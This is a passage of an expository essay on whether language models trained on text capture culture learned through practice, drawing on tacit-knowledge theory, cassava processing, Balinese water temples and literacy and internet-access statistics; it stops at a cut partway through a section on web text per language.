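# Whether Language Models Trained on Text Capture Culture That Lives in Practice

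## What practice-based culture is and what language models learn from

Practice-based culture is the part of a community's skills, norms and meanings that people learn by taking part in an activity rather than by reading about it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text. Researchers disagree about how much of this culture the models pick up, and about whether they underrepresent the people who live by it. These questions matter most for communities that do not write, and for those whose living depends on a particular stretch of land or water.

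A family that keeps cattle and goats on dry grassland has to decide when to move them. The adults look at the grass and at whether the animals are giving less milk. When a cousin reports rain two valleys away, they consider how reliable that cousin has been. Custom determines who may water animals at which well, and whose opinion counts when the adults disagree. A ten-year-old who walks with the herd picks up most of this over several years without lessons.

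Some of it could reach a training corpus, the text (mostly from the web and books) that developers use to train a language model. Weather services publish rainfall records. A development agency may report that families in the district go north at the end of the dry season, and a newspaper will cover the move if it leads to a fight over a well. An anthropologist may have written down the rules for the wells. A corpus is much less likely to capture the look of a cow that will not survive another week's walk, or the tone a grandmother uses to end the discussion. It can therefore contain a fair amount about the move but very little about how people decide on it.

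### Three kinds of culture that overlap

The herding family's decision is practice-based because of how people learn it. It is also largely oral, a term that refers to the medium. Oral culture is whatever people keep and pass on in speech, song and performance. Finally, the decision is resource-bound, meaning that the practices and norms behind it depend on local land, water, animals, tools or income, and change when these change.

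The three descriptions are distinct, even though one family's decision fits all of them. An oral epic consists entirely of words, so a listener with a recorder can transcribe it, though the transcript will lose the singer's timing and the audience's replies. A farmer with a degree in agronomy may read widely in her field, still judge with her hands whether the soil is dry enough to plough, and never write about how she does it. The rules for sharing an irrigation canal depend entirely on that canal, yet they may be printed and posted in the water users' office.

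Practice-based culture also exists outside poor or remote communities, including in physics laboratories. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how Western laboratories tried to repeat a measurement that Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had been making for twenty years. The team measured the quality factor of sapphire, which is roughly how long a crystal keeps ringing after a knock. The Western groups could not reproduce the Russian values and began to doubt them. Trust returned only when Russian and Western scientists made the measurements together, and Collins concluded that laboratory visits pass on things that published papers leave out. Unlike these scientists, a non-literate community has no papers to accompany its skills, so a distant reader has much less to start from.

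Descriptions of resource-bound culture become outdated. A 1970 account of a grazing route, accurate when written, becomes misleading once somebody fences the route or the wells dry up. The old account stays in the library, and a language model may learn from it alongside anything written since.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model estimates how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) is, given the preceding text. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) point out in *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* that the idea is old, and that very large corpora and a newer type of neural network have made it work unusually well.

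In outline, developers train a language model by collecting text and cutting it into tokens. The model receives a stretch of that text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and moves on to the next stretch. Large models go through trillions of tokens this way.

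The training program adds up penalties for poor predictions over the whole corpus, so a subject that fills one page in ten million has little effect on the model, however much it matters to the people who live by it. But predicting text well sometimes takes more than remembering phrases. Knowing some regularities about drought and livestock helps a model continue a sentence that begins "The rains had failed, so the family", and it can learn these from sentences that weren't written to teach herding.

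Grieve and colleagues argue that a language model models the variety of language its corpus represents, even if nobody has identified that variety or the corpus represents it badly. They define a variety by who produces the language (dialect), in what kind of situation (register) and when (period). On their account, a corpus is a sample from a larger population of texts, and people who collect whatever is easiest to get will generally end up with an unrepresentative sample. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a very large public collection of web pages, and describe the language in their corpora only in very general terms.

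This account explains only part of the herders' case. Linguists of this school count a conversation as a text, so the family's talk about the cousin's report belongs to the population, and it is missing from the sample because nobody recorded it. A hand on a cow's flank is not a text. Better sampling of language may bring in what people say about the touch, but it will not bring in the touch itself. Much of the disagreement over language models and practice is about how large this wordless part is and how much of it matters. Grieve and colleagues do not try to settle this. Their position paper argues for more carefully built corpora and gives reason to expect gaps, but it does not measure them for herders or anyone else.

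After this first stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They usually begin with sample conversations in which people have written good replies. Then they ask people to choose the best of several answers to the same question. They use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and they adjust the language model until its answers get higher scores from the second model. Developers now often add scores from other models, and automatic checks for questions with definite right answers.

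Feedback of this kind can change which parts of its learning a model uses, but it is a poor way to add knowledge the corpus lacked. Someone who has never kept animals will tend to choose whichever of two answers about moving a herd reads better, and a confident general answer often reads better than a hesitant local one. The resulting conversational style is also narrow. Grieve and colleagues remark that ChatGPT's form of dialogue is much less diverse and more artificial than everyday English conversation. So when a chatbot's answer leaves out the herders' way of seeing things, the cause may be the corpus or this later stage of training.

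### How practice gets into text, and whose

Practice reaches text by three routes: insiders write about it, outsiders describe it, or it leaves passing traces in writing about something else.

Insiders are best placed to describe a practice accurately. A herder's son might write a memoir, or a pastoralists' association might publish a petition about a blocked stock route. But such accounts require someone who can write, has a way to publish and sees a reason to do so, often in a national language not spoken at home. Web text is also very unevenly divided among languages.

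Literacy statistics give a rough idea of who cannot put their own culture into writing. The measure is undemanding, since people aged 15 and over count as literate if they can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. *Literacy rates among adults* (Our World in Data, 2026) gives this definition for the figures from UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and culture. By that standard, 88 per cent of the world's adults were literate in 2024, against 69 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026). UNESCO's latest estimate is that 739 million people lack basic literacy, almost two-thirds of them women. *60 years on, global literacy reaches 88%* (Banerjee, 2026) breaks the estimate down by region, with 347 million people in Central and Southern Asia and 225 million in sub-Saharan Africa.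 The sub-Saharan figure was 196 million in 2015, and it grew even as the literacy rate rose because population growth outpaced the gains in literacy.

Our World in Data cautions that these figures do not measure whether a person can fill in a job application or follow written health instructions. The insider route requires people to write an account of their own work that a stranger could understand, which is harder than either, so the share of adults who could do it must be well below 88 per cent.

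Limited internet access further reduces how much practice-based culture reaches online text. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion are offline. The share online is 82 per cent in cities and 63 per cent in rural areas, where most herding, fishing and farming take place. It is 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income countries. Lack of network coverage explains only a little of this, since about 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network. Lack of a phone is a likelier obstacle, as 57 per cent of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. People who are online also don't necessarily publish anything. The UN Statistics Division report finds that 59 per cent of internet users have at least basic skills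 in creating digital content, though only about a hundred countries report such data.

The figures of 739 million and 2 billion count people who are unlikely to write the text that language models learn from. The two groups overlap to an unknown extent, and neither figure measures how many people the models miss, because people who never write anything still appear in what others write. A grandmother who cannot write, for example, may have a grandson who posts about her every week.

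When people don't write about themselves, language models have to learn about them mostly from outsiders' descriptions. Anthropologists, missionaries, vets, tax officials, aid workers and travellers have all written about herders, each with particular questions in mind. Vets recorded disease, for example, and tax officials counted livestock. A corpus that includes their writing also reflects their choices about what to record, and a good deal of impatience with people who would not stay in one place.

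The anthropologist Clifford Geertz gave the standard vocabulary for what such descriptions can miss. His essay *Thick Description* (1973) borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A third boy imitates the wink to make fun of it. A camera would record much the same movement each time. A thin description reports only the movement, while a thick description explains what it means to people who share the code, so that a reader can tell the twitch from the wink and the wink from the parody.

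In the herding case, "the family left two days after its neighbours" is a thin description. A thick description might add that the family waited out of courtesy to a household in mourning, and that everybody at the next well understood this. A model trained only on thin reports might answer many questions about dates and routes correctly but wrongly attribute the delay to the weather. Thick description is also a kind of writing, and Geertz was defending it, so his distinction cannot by itself show that writing fails to capture practice. It does give reason to suspect that much of what outsiders have written about a given practice is thin.

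Passing traces, which are brief mentions of a practice in texts about something else, are the hardest route to assess. A court judgment over a trampled maize field mentions in half a sentence that the herd always crossed there after the harvest. A market report notes that goat prices fell the week before a festival. Neither author was trying to describe herding, so neither tidied it up for readers. Each trace is fragmentary and open to several readings, but a model is trained on far more of them than any scholar could read.

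### What goes unsaid

People who write about their own practice still leave out some of their tacit knowledge, which is knowledge they use without stating it because they need not, do not or cannot. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who made the idea famous, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what prevents people from stating it.

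Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, they may assume everyone already knows it, or nobody may have asked. For example, a herder doesn't explain that goats go through the gate before cattle because everyone she has talked to already knew it. The obstacle lies in the relations between people, and asking the right question can remove it.

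Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body, such as the ability to ride a bicycle or milk a nervous animal. People who have the skill cannot say how they do it, though Collins allows that scientists might in principle work it out and write it down. The Japanese electronics firm Matsushita did something similar in the 1980s, when it was developing a bread-making machine and could not get it to knead properly. Ikuko Tanaka, from the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel. After imitating him and practicing for a time, she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers needed a year of trial and error to make a prototype do the same, partly by adding ribs inside the dough case. The phrase "twisting stretch" has since been available to readers and could appear in any training corpus, but it took an apprenticeship to find it, and knowing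 the phrase does not give someone a baker's skill.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Collins's example is language, whose rules change with the society that speaks it and which nobody has written out in full. Knowing whether a two-day delay counts as a courtesy or a slight is another example. The answer can change within a few years, and people keep up by living among others who are doing the same. Collins holds that we do not know how to make such knowledge explicit and cannot even imagine how we would.

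His choice of example has become awkward, because language models handle the rules of language very well after training on text in which hardly anyone states those rules. One reply is that fluency in using words falls short of belonging to the society that keeps changing them. Another is that collective knowledge leaves a thicker deposit in text than Collins's scheme would lead one to expect. His three kinds mark out what people can tell one another. How much a statistical learner can extract from things that people wrote for other reasons is a further matter, and the scheme was not built to decide it. (Collins also has a separate idea, interactional expertise, about how far conversation alone can take an outsider.)

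### Three questions to keep apart

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a particular family should move its herd, and it gives an answer that is obviously wrong to any herder in the district. The failure could have three different causes, and people who argue about language models and culture often have different ones in mind.

On the in-principle view, no amount of text can convey the essential part of a practice. If that is right, training on a larger corpus would make a model's answers longer and more polished, but they would still lack that part.

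On the coverage view, text could convey most of a cultural practice, but existing text leaves much of it out because the people who know the practice have not written about it, and those who have written about it did not ask them. The remedy would be to record more of the practice and record it better.

A training corpus may contain a good account of a practice that has no effect on the model's answer, either because the account is one page among billions or because later training favoured a smoother reply. According to the inference view, which is more hopeful on this point, models recover much of a practice even from indirect traces.

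The laughable answer does not show which of these went wrong, but a few simple checks would narrow it down. A researcher could first give the model a herder's own detailed account and ask again. If the answer is now sensible, text can convey what this question requires, and either the training data contained no such account or the model failed to learn from it. A search of the training data would show which, if the developer allows one. If the answer is still bad, the researcher could give the same account to a careful reader who has never kept animals. If she answers well, the problem is in the model. If she does no better than the model, either the account is poor or the practice cannot be put into words, and somebody would have to walk with the herd to find out which.

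## The view that text cannot carry what is learned by doing

Supporters of the in-principle view would not expect the herder's written account to be enough. A reader could learn it by heart, they would say, and still move the herd in the wrong week. They can draw on six thinkers who wrote between 1945 and 1998 about how people learn and what they know, and who did not have language models in mind. Combined and applied to models, the argument has six premises:

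1. Knowing how to do something differs from knowing truths about it, and no number of truths adds up to it. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued for this.
2. People who use a skill rely on particulars that they cannot list. This is Michael Polanyi's point in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966).
3. Much of a culture, including its manners and moral judgements, consists of skills like these. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made the case in *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1972), and the anthropologist Maurice Bloch in *Language, Anthropology and Cognitive Science* (1991).
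4. Writing detaches words from the situations in which people spoke them. This comes from *Orality and Literacy* (1982) by Walter Ong, a scholar of oral cultures.
5. What a competent person does next depends on local conditions that general statements leave out. The political scientist James Scott supplies this premise in *Seeing Like a State* (1998).
6. A training corpus consists of writing. This follows from how developers build language models, and nobody disputes it.

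Together the premises lead to the in-principle view, which is a stronger claim than most of these authors made.

### Rules and the skill of using them

Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule, tactic and tip he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't notice when a tip applies or can't see how to apply it. A further rule about when to use the tips would not help, since he would have to apply that one too. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the same point about instructions that involve a screwdriver. They work only for someone who already knows what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If that knowledge also came from instructions, those would depend on earlier instructions, and so on without end, so at some point people must be able to act well without instructions.

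Ryle meant this to cover social life as well as games. His examples of knowing how include making good jokes, persuading juries and behaving at funerals. A visitor to the herders' district might know every rule of mourning and still stay too long with the bereaved family.

However, he wrote that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he thought maxims and recipes were useful to learners. But he claimed that memorising the recipes doesn't make anyone a cook. He thought people become skilled through exercises, guided by criticism and examples.

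That last point complicates the use of Ryle's argument against language models. A model in training practises on examples of writing rather than memorising maxims about it, and the training program corrects each guess. The corpus contains actual arguments, jokes and letters of condolence, which are themselves performances of the skill. But it contains only what people have written about milking a nervous cow, so Ryle's argument has much more force for skills like that.

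Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson attacked the distinction itself in *Knowing How* (2001). They answer the regress by arguing that people can act on a truth without first thinking about it. Someone who turns a doorknob knows that this will open the door, but she doesn't stop to think about that first. They then argue that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a truth, namely that a certain way of riding is a way for oneself to ride. If skills are knowledge of truths, a text that states those truths might seem to convey the skill.

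That last step fails in Stanley and Williamson's own example. Hannah, who cannot ride a bicycle, watches a cyclist while a friend tells her, correctly, that this is a way for her to ride too. She now knows the relevant truth but still doesn't know how to ride. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that she must grasp the truth under what they call a practical mode of presentation. A page can state the truth, but nothing in their account implies that reading it gives anyone this practical grasp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* replies differently, arguing that Ryle was attacking the idea that intelligent action needs separate acts of considering truths, and that critics who appeal to inner states of grasping propositions assume something he disputed. Philosophers still disagree about how to classify knowledge, but both sides can accept that Hannah needs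 to practise riding.

Ryle allowed that someone could state the reasons behind a skilled performance, so the claim that part of a skill cannot be put into words has to come from Polanyi. He noticed that people using a skill attend to its result and rely on much that they don't attend to. A person feeling her way with a stick attends to the ground at its tip and hardly notices the pressure on her palm, though she could not find the kerb without it. A pianist who turns her attention to her fingers may stumble.

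Polanyi also considered an apparent counterexample, in which a witness seems to tell police what a face looked like by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. But the witness has to match the pictures against his memory, and he can't say how he does that. On this account, every explicit record depends on an unstated skill in the people who make and read it.

This limits what people can explain, but an observer may still discover what they can't put into words, as Tanaka did with the baker's twist. If a herder can't explain how she recognises a sick cow, somebody might be able to identify the signs she uses by recording her judgements and what happened to the animals.

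### Manners, judgement and the spoken word

Bourdieu extended the argument from individual skills to social life with his fieldwork among the Kabyle, a Berber people of northern Algeria. A Kabyle who receives a gift is expected to give one in return. Handing back the same thing at once in effect refuses the gift, and waiting too long looks ungrateful. An anthropologist who writes that the Kabyle reciprocate gifts has stated a true rule, but she has left out the delay, which is how people show most of their tact or contempt.

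Bourdieu argued that the Kabyle are guided by habitus, lasting dispositions formed by growing up in particular conditions, which let people act appropriately in new situations without consulting rules. He also warned that people who explain their customs to an outsider in interviews tend to give tidy, official-sounding rules, which describe their conduct much as a map describes a walk. If he is right, recording more interviews would mainly add such rules to the corpus.

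Bloch's example comes from the Zafimaniry of Madagascar, who clear patches of forest to farm. An experienced farmer can look at a patch and judge within moments whether it will make a good field, though the judgement depends on the vegetation, the slope, the soil and the water. Bloch argued that she judges too quickly to be working through a chain of sentences. He concluded that people hold much everyday cultural knowledge in a form unlike language, and that putting it into words changes its character. He thought anthropologists should be wary when informants explain fluently why they do something.

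To show that such knowledge is possible, Bloch pointed to connectionist computer models, which store what they learn in the strengths of many connections rather than in a list of rules. Language models descend from this work. A model would therefore not need to store sentences about forest plots to judge them well, so Bloch's point about the form of knowledge does not count against it. The difficulty is that the model has only what people wrote about forests and harvests, while the farmer learned from the forests and harvests themselves.

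Stephen Turner doubted that practices contain a shared, hidden element that text could miss. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994) he objected that theorists see people behaving alike and infer a common inner cause, such as a habitus, without explaining how the same cause gets into each of them. A child can learn only from other people's visible behaviour and from the corrections she herself receives, so two children could come to act alike through quite different habits.

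Turner's objection would help the case for language models up to a point. If people learn a practice from public performances, each in their own way, a model might also learn to produce the right answers in its own way. But a defender of Bourdieu can stop claiming that habits are shared and still claim that they are trained. Turner himself explains habits by exposure and feedback. A ten-year-old with a herd gets feedback from animals that thrive or sicken and from adults who laugh at her, while a model in its first stage of training gets feedback on its guesses about the next word. The objection therefore weakens the idea of a collective store of hidden knowledge, including Collins's collective tacit knowledge, but doesn't remove the difference in training.

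Ong wrote about the part of culture that already consists of words. He argued that in a community without writing, speech is always an event among people who are present, and speakers adapt what they say to the occasion. One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt. In the early twentieth century, British officials in what is now Ghana wrote down a Gonja account of the state's founder, who had seven sons, each the ruler of one of its seven divisions. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and the founder in the story had five sons. For the Gonja, the story explained the present divisions and had changed along with them, though a reader with both versions may take the later one for a mistake.

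Ong also made larger claims about how literacy changes thought, and these are less well supported. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia, some of whom learn a local script outside school, and reported in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) that this literacy made little difference on most of their tests of general reasoning. The in-principle view depends only on the narrower point that a transcript removes a speech from its occasion. Even this establishes less than it may seem to, because a writer can also describe the occasion.

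### Cassava and the reasons people cannot give

Bitter cassava, a root that feeds hundreds of millions of people, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon grate the roots, wash and squeeze the pulp to separate the liquid from the fibre and starch, leave the solids to stand for a few days, and then bake them into bread. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this work famous in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). According to Mercier and Morin's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, he estimated that it takes about a quarter of the women's day, and relied on measurements by Darna Dufour's team showing that the cyanide falls at every stage.

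The early steps have obvious benefits because they remove the bitterness and prevent violent sickness. The last step removes a small residue that could cause goitre or nerve damage after years of eating the bread. A woman who skipped it would notice nothing for a long time, and when she fell ill she would probably not connect the illness with the bread. Henrich concluded that such steps survive because people trust what their elders did over their own reasoning. The harm can be hard to see even in places where cassava poisoning is known. In districts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo with konzo, a paralysis associated with bitter cassava, *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes reduced mental performance even in children who do not have the disease.

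Mercier and Morin suspected that the women had a simpler motive, so they asked Dufour. She told them that standing gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that the Tukanoans prefer, and that people often remark on how well a particular woman makes it. The step also takes time but little effort. Mercier and Morin admit that the custom itself could have produced the taste for this bread, and they suggest offering bread made with and without the step to people from other cultures. Until somebody runs that test, the safest reading is that the women have a reason for the last step other than its effect on toxins.

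Chemists have since published the toxicological reason. *Naturally Occurring Plant Food Toxicants and the Role of Food Processing Methods* explains that grating breaks open the cells and exposes the cyanide compound to an enzyme that splits it, so the cyanide escapes as gas. Cooking whole roots first usually leaves half or more of the cyanide in place, according to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, probably because the heat disables the enzyme. A language model can learn all of this and could then explain the sequence better than many people who carry it out. So although cassava is good evidence that practitioners cannot always state why a practice works, it does little to show that text can't carry the explanation.

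Someone who knows only the chemistry could still wrongly conclude that the Tukanoans should plant low-cyanide cassava. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, note that the Tukanoans have such varieties available but mainly grow the toxic ones. The toxic varieties yield more, and Dufour (2017), in *Toxic Varieties of Manioc in Amazonia*, found that the women choose varieties chiefly by the food they intend to make. Those reasons are now in print too, but only because an anthropologist went there and asked about them.

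### Rice, water and pests in Bali

Scott called practical knowledge of this sort metis, Greek for cunning intelligence. A ship's captain can cross an ocean using general principles of navigation, but a local pilot takes over near the harbour because those principles are not enough to guide the ship through the local currents and sandbanks. Scott was mainly concerned with governments that replace such knowledge with uniform plans, but one of his examples also shows that metis can sometimes be stated in a sentence. New England settlers learned from a Native American adviser to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. This advice works better than a date in an almanac because oak leaves respond to local spring conditions.

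The rice terraces of Bali are a harder case, because the right time to plant depends on what other farmers do as well as on the season. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) describes the problem. If neighbouring farmers harvest and leave their fields fallow at the same time, pests lose their habitat and crop losses stay at around 1 per cent. Under continual cropping, losses can exceed 50 per cent. But fields need the most water at the start of planting, so if too many farmers plant at once, the rivers cannot supply them all.

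Farmers settle the timing through associations called subaks and a network of water temples. In one irrigation system, representatives of ten subaks meet once a year at a temple to choose a cropping pattern. An outsider would see a religious gathering, and official reports described the temples as a "rice cult".

In the 1970s the government, on the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, required farmers to plant new high-yielding rice two or three times a year. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70 per cent of the terraces in south-central Bali, and farmers had abandoned the temples' schedules. District offices soon reported chaos in the water supply and pest outbreaks. Officials introduced a variety that resisted the brown planthopper, but a virus attacked it. They replaced it with one that resisted the virus, but a fungus attacked that. Harvests fell sharply between 1982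 and 1985, and some areas lost nearly their entire crop. *SBE Nuggets*, from the US National Science Foundation, which funded the anthropologist Stephen Lansing's research, recounts that Lansing tried to persuade development officials that the temple rituals managed water and pests, but they went ahead anyway.

Lansing and Miller treat this as a natural experiment on the temples. It is a rough one, because the rice varieties and the number of crops changed along with the timing, and the new varieties tended to be more vulnerable to pests. The collapse shows that the combined changes failed, but not how much of the damage came from losing the temples' coordination. Still, farmers pressed to restore coordinated planting against the advice of consultants and officials, and the government later supported the temples' role in pest control.

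### From fair sharing to a planting date

The Balinese case also supports an argument about values, which is relevant because much research on culture and language models studies stated values. Suppose everyone on a hillside agrees that farmers should share fairly. With Lansing and Miller's simplest model, one can ask what that agreement commits them to.

The model has two farmers, one upstream of the other, and two possible planting dates. A full harvest counts as 1. If both plant on the same date, the upstream farmer takes the water he needs and the downstream farmer loses a fraction δ of her crop. If they plant on different dates, there is enough water for both, but pests move between the fields and each farmer loses a fraction ρ. The joint harvest is 2 − δ if they plant on the same date and 2 − 2ρ if they don't, so the same date is better for the pair whenever ρ is more than half of δ.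 But the downstream farmer bears the whole water loss, so she prefers the same date only if ρ is at least as large as δ.

Suppose the water loss δ is 0.4. What the pair should do then depends on the pests:

| Pest loss if they plant apart (ρ) | Harvests apart (upstream, downstream) | Harvests together, with no water given up | Best plan for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.0, 0.6 | Plant apart |
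| 0.3 | 0.7, 0.7 | 1.0, 0.6 | Plant together, with the upstream farmer giving up enough water to bear at least a quarter of the loss |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.6 | Plant together; the downstream farmer gains even if she receives no extra water |

The downstream farmer will join only if her neighbour takes at least a quarter of the loss, the share shown in the middle row. She gets 0.7 by planting apart, so she can accept at most 0.3 of the total loss of 0.4, and her neighbour must take the remaining 0.1.

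Sharing fairly means planting at different times when there are few pests, and planting together and giving up water when there are more. When there are many, it's unclear whether the upstream farmer owes his neighbour anything, because she is already better off than she would be alone but still harvests much less than he does. People who agree that sharing should be fair may disagree about that case. Two villages with the same value could act in opposite ways, and a planner who copied one village's rule to the other would do harm while upholding the value they share.

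Real subaks seem to behave roughly like this. Lansing and Miller compared farmers in three pairs of neighbouring subaks and found that upstream farmers worried mostly about pests and downstream farmers mostly about water. Videotapes of monthly meetings between subaks showed more synchronised planting in years of heavy pest damage and more fragmentation in years of light rain. A document that recorded only the farmers' commitment to sharing would have been the same in both kinds of year.

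A critic can reply that this is a shortage of information, not a limit of text. The table is text, and so is a rule such as "plant together when the pest loss would exceed half the water loss". Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer had gone much further in 1993 with a computer simulation of 172 subaks on two rivers. At the end of each simulated year, every subak compared its harvest with those of its four nearest neighbours and copied the schedule of the most successful one. Within ten simulated years the subaks settled into stable patterns that matched those of the real temple system. Lansing and Miller report a correlation of about 0.9 between the simulation's predicted yields and actual yields over two harvests in 1989. If a few lines of code can reproduce the logic of the temples, a language model can presumably learn it from a description of the code.

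*Coordination in irrigation systems* (2006) reanalysed the original model and found that the subaks' ability to organise themselves was sensitive to the assumptions about pests and about how farmers decide, although the Santa Fe Institute quotes Lansing as saying that in repeated runs it was "almost impossible not to grow" a temple network. *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) compared a later version of the model with satellite images of six regions and found that it closely matched the sizes of the patches of land on the same schedule. That version left out the lengthy discussions in which farmers try to anticipate pests and water shortages, and the bargaining over the small canals between fields. Copying the best neighbour was enough to produce the pattern on the map, but that doesn't show that farmers do only this, let alone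 that someone who had read the code could take part in a subak meeting.

Even so, the critic is largely right. Researchers have put the general logic of the system into words and equations, and a farmer could type most of the local facts into a message. The argument from local resources shows that a stated value needs current local facts before it can guide anyone. No fixed corpus will be enough, because the pests and the rainfall change after it is complete, but the argument doesn't rule out other kinds of text, such as the farmer's message.

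Ryle's problem about applying rules is all that remains of the in-principle view. Somebody has to recognise which facts matter. Officials in Bali had mentioned the temples in their reports but did not see that a ritual calendar was also an irrigation schedule. More reports of the same kind would not have helped them. Lansing recognised the calendar's second function after fieldwork, then explained it in writing for people who had never been to Bali.

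### What the view predicts about language models

The in-principle view is compatible with many successes. A model could list the steps for preparing cassava, define habitus and explain why Balinese farmers plant together, because text carries all of this information. The view predicts that models will fail when a case requires a practitioner's judgement and no text has already given the answer, and that this failure will persist as corpora grow. It also predicts that people who learn a craft from a model's instructions will do about as well as people with a good manual, and clearly worse than apprentices.

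The result of a test of judgement depends partly on who describes the case. A Zafimaniry farmer who describes a patch of forest to the model has already picked out the features that matter, so a correct answer may depend more on her judgement than on the model's. A surveyor who has never farmed may omit the one thing she would have looked for. Researchers could give the same new descriptions to experienced farmers, to careful readers who have never farmed and to models trained only on text. The in-principle view predicts that the farmers will agree with one another and that the readers and the models will agree with them much less often. If the models agree with the farmers as often as the farmers agree among themselves, the view is wrong about that kind of judgement. If the farmers can't judge from the descriptions either, the descriptions don't convey the case adequately, and the test can't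 measure the models' judgement.

If a model did well, a defender of this view might still say that it doesn't know how to farm, since it has never cleared a field. That would be true in Ryle's sense, but it would no longer be a claim about what the model's answers lack, and it wouldn't matter to someone who wanted advice about a patch of forest.

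## The view that text could carry it but the existing record leaves it out

Lansing had to go to Bali to learn what the water temples did, but afterwards he could explain it in print. Supporters of the coverage view think people could write down most practice-based culture in the same way, but that hardly anyone who knows a practice well has done so.

Deepak Varuvel Dennison, who studies the design of AI systems at Cornell University, makes this case in the Aeon essay *Holes in the web* (2025). One of his examples is the Neerugantis, a community that managed linked lakes in Bengaluru, in southern India, for centuries. They controlled the flow of water, cleared silt and advised farmers on what to grow, depending on the rains. Distant dams and private borewells pushed them out of this work. The city has since built roads and bus stops over some of the lakes, and it now floods in May and runs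 short of water in March. A social worker told Dennison that people restoring the lakes often ask Neeruganti elders for advice. The elders can evidently put a useful part of their knowledge into words, but they do so aloud, in their own language, and almost none of it is online.

Dennison doesn't claim that everything missing from the internet is true. His father put off surgery for a tumour on his tongue and took a traditional healer's herbal remedy instead. The tumour disappeared, but Dennison still finds it hard to believe that the remedy worked. A fuller record would contain useless remedies as well as good advice about water.

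In *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026), first published in the Guardian, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the historian Ada Palmer describe a gap that affects literate people too. They point out that models learn from writing and from scripted speech in films and television, but from hardly any of the unscripted conversation that makes up most human speech. For example, people's online quarrels are permanently recorded, but the phone calls in which they make up are not.

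Historians know this kind of distortion well. Cicero wrote about a tenth of all surviving Latin, according to Schneier and Palmer, and his works contain 70 per cent of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". Page for page, he used it about 21 times as often as everyone else whose Latin survives. A reader who took surviving Latin as a fair sample would overestimate how preoccupied other Romans were with their republic.

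Their evidence about the models is weaker. When someone told ChatGPT "I hate Beth!", it affirmed the feeling, offered to listen and asked what was going on, at greater length than anyone would in conversation. A shortage of recorded conversation may be part of the reason. But people who rate chatbots' answers may prefer replies like this, and training on their ratings could produce the same style even in a model that had learned from plenty of conversation.

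### Who writes, and about whom

An elderly Neeruganti woman might know what to sow below a half-silted lake when the June rains have been poor, but be among the hundreds of millions of adults who cannot write or the 2 billion people who are offline. Internet access also tends to favour men, city dwellers and people with more schooling and money, as Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*.

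Illiteracy and lack of internet access can affect the same people, so it would be a mistake to multiply them as if they were independent. In a village where half the people can write and half are online, a quarter could post about their work if the two were unrelated, but half could if the same people had both advantages. However, that half would be the better-off villagers, who may know least about the fields.

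Somebody else might still put the woman's advice on the web. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, a review of more than 90 papers, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) warn that models are likely to learn about cultures with little digital presence from outsiders' thin descriptions, without the people's own explanations. For example, a survey of the lakes might record the order in which the Neerugantis opened the sluices but omit that this order kept the peace between two villages.

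The warning is plausible, but Adilazuarda and colleagues do not measure how much of any culture's text was written by outsiders. The closest evidence in their review concerns Hindi pronouns. Hindi has several words for "you", and speakers choose among them based on age, rank and closeness. A team led by Sunayana Sitaram found in 2023 that ChatGPT had learned only a simplified version of these conventions. Hindi speakers presumably wrote most of the Hindi that the model learned from, so a model can apparently learn a convention incompletely even when insiders wrote the text.

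Language is another obstacle, since many languages have no official writing system. In many former colonies, people need English, French or another European language to deal with the courts, the schools and the formal economy, although Smart and colleagues note that often only an educated elite can use it. Someone who writes down the woman's advice may therefore have little reason to write it in the language she used.

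### How much web text each language has

Dividing a language's share of web text by its speakers' share of the world's population gives a rough measure of the imbalance. A result of 1 means the language has text in proportion to its number of speakers, and 0.1 means it has a tenth of that amount.

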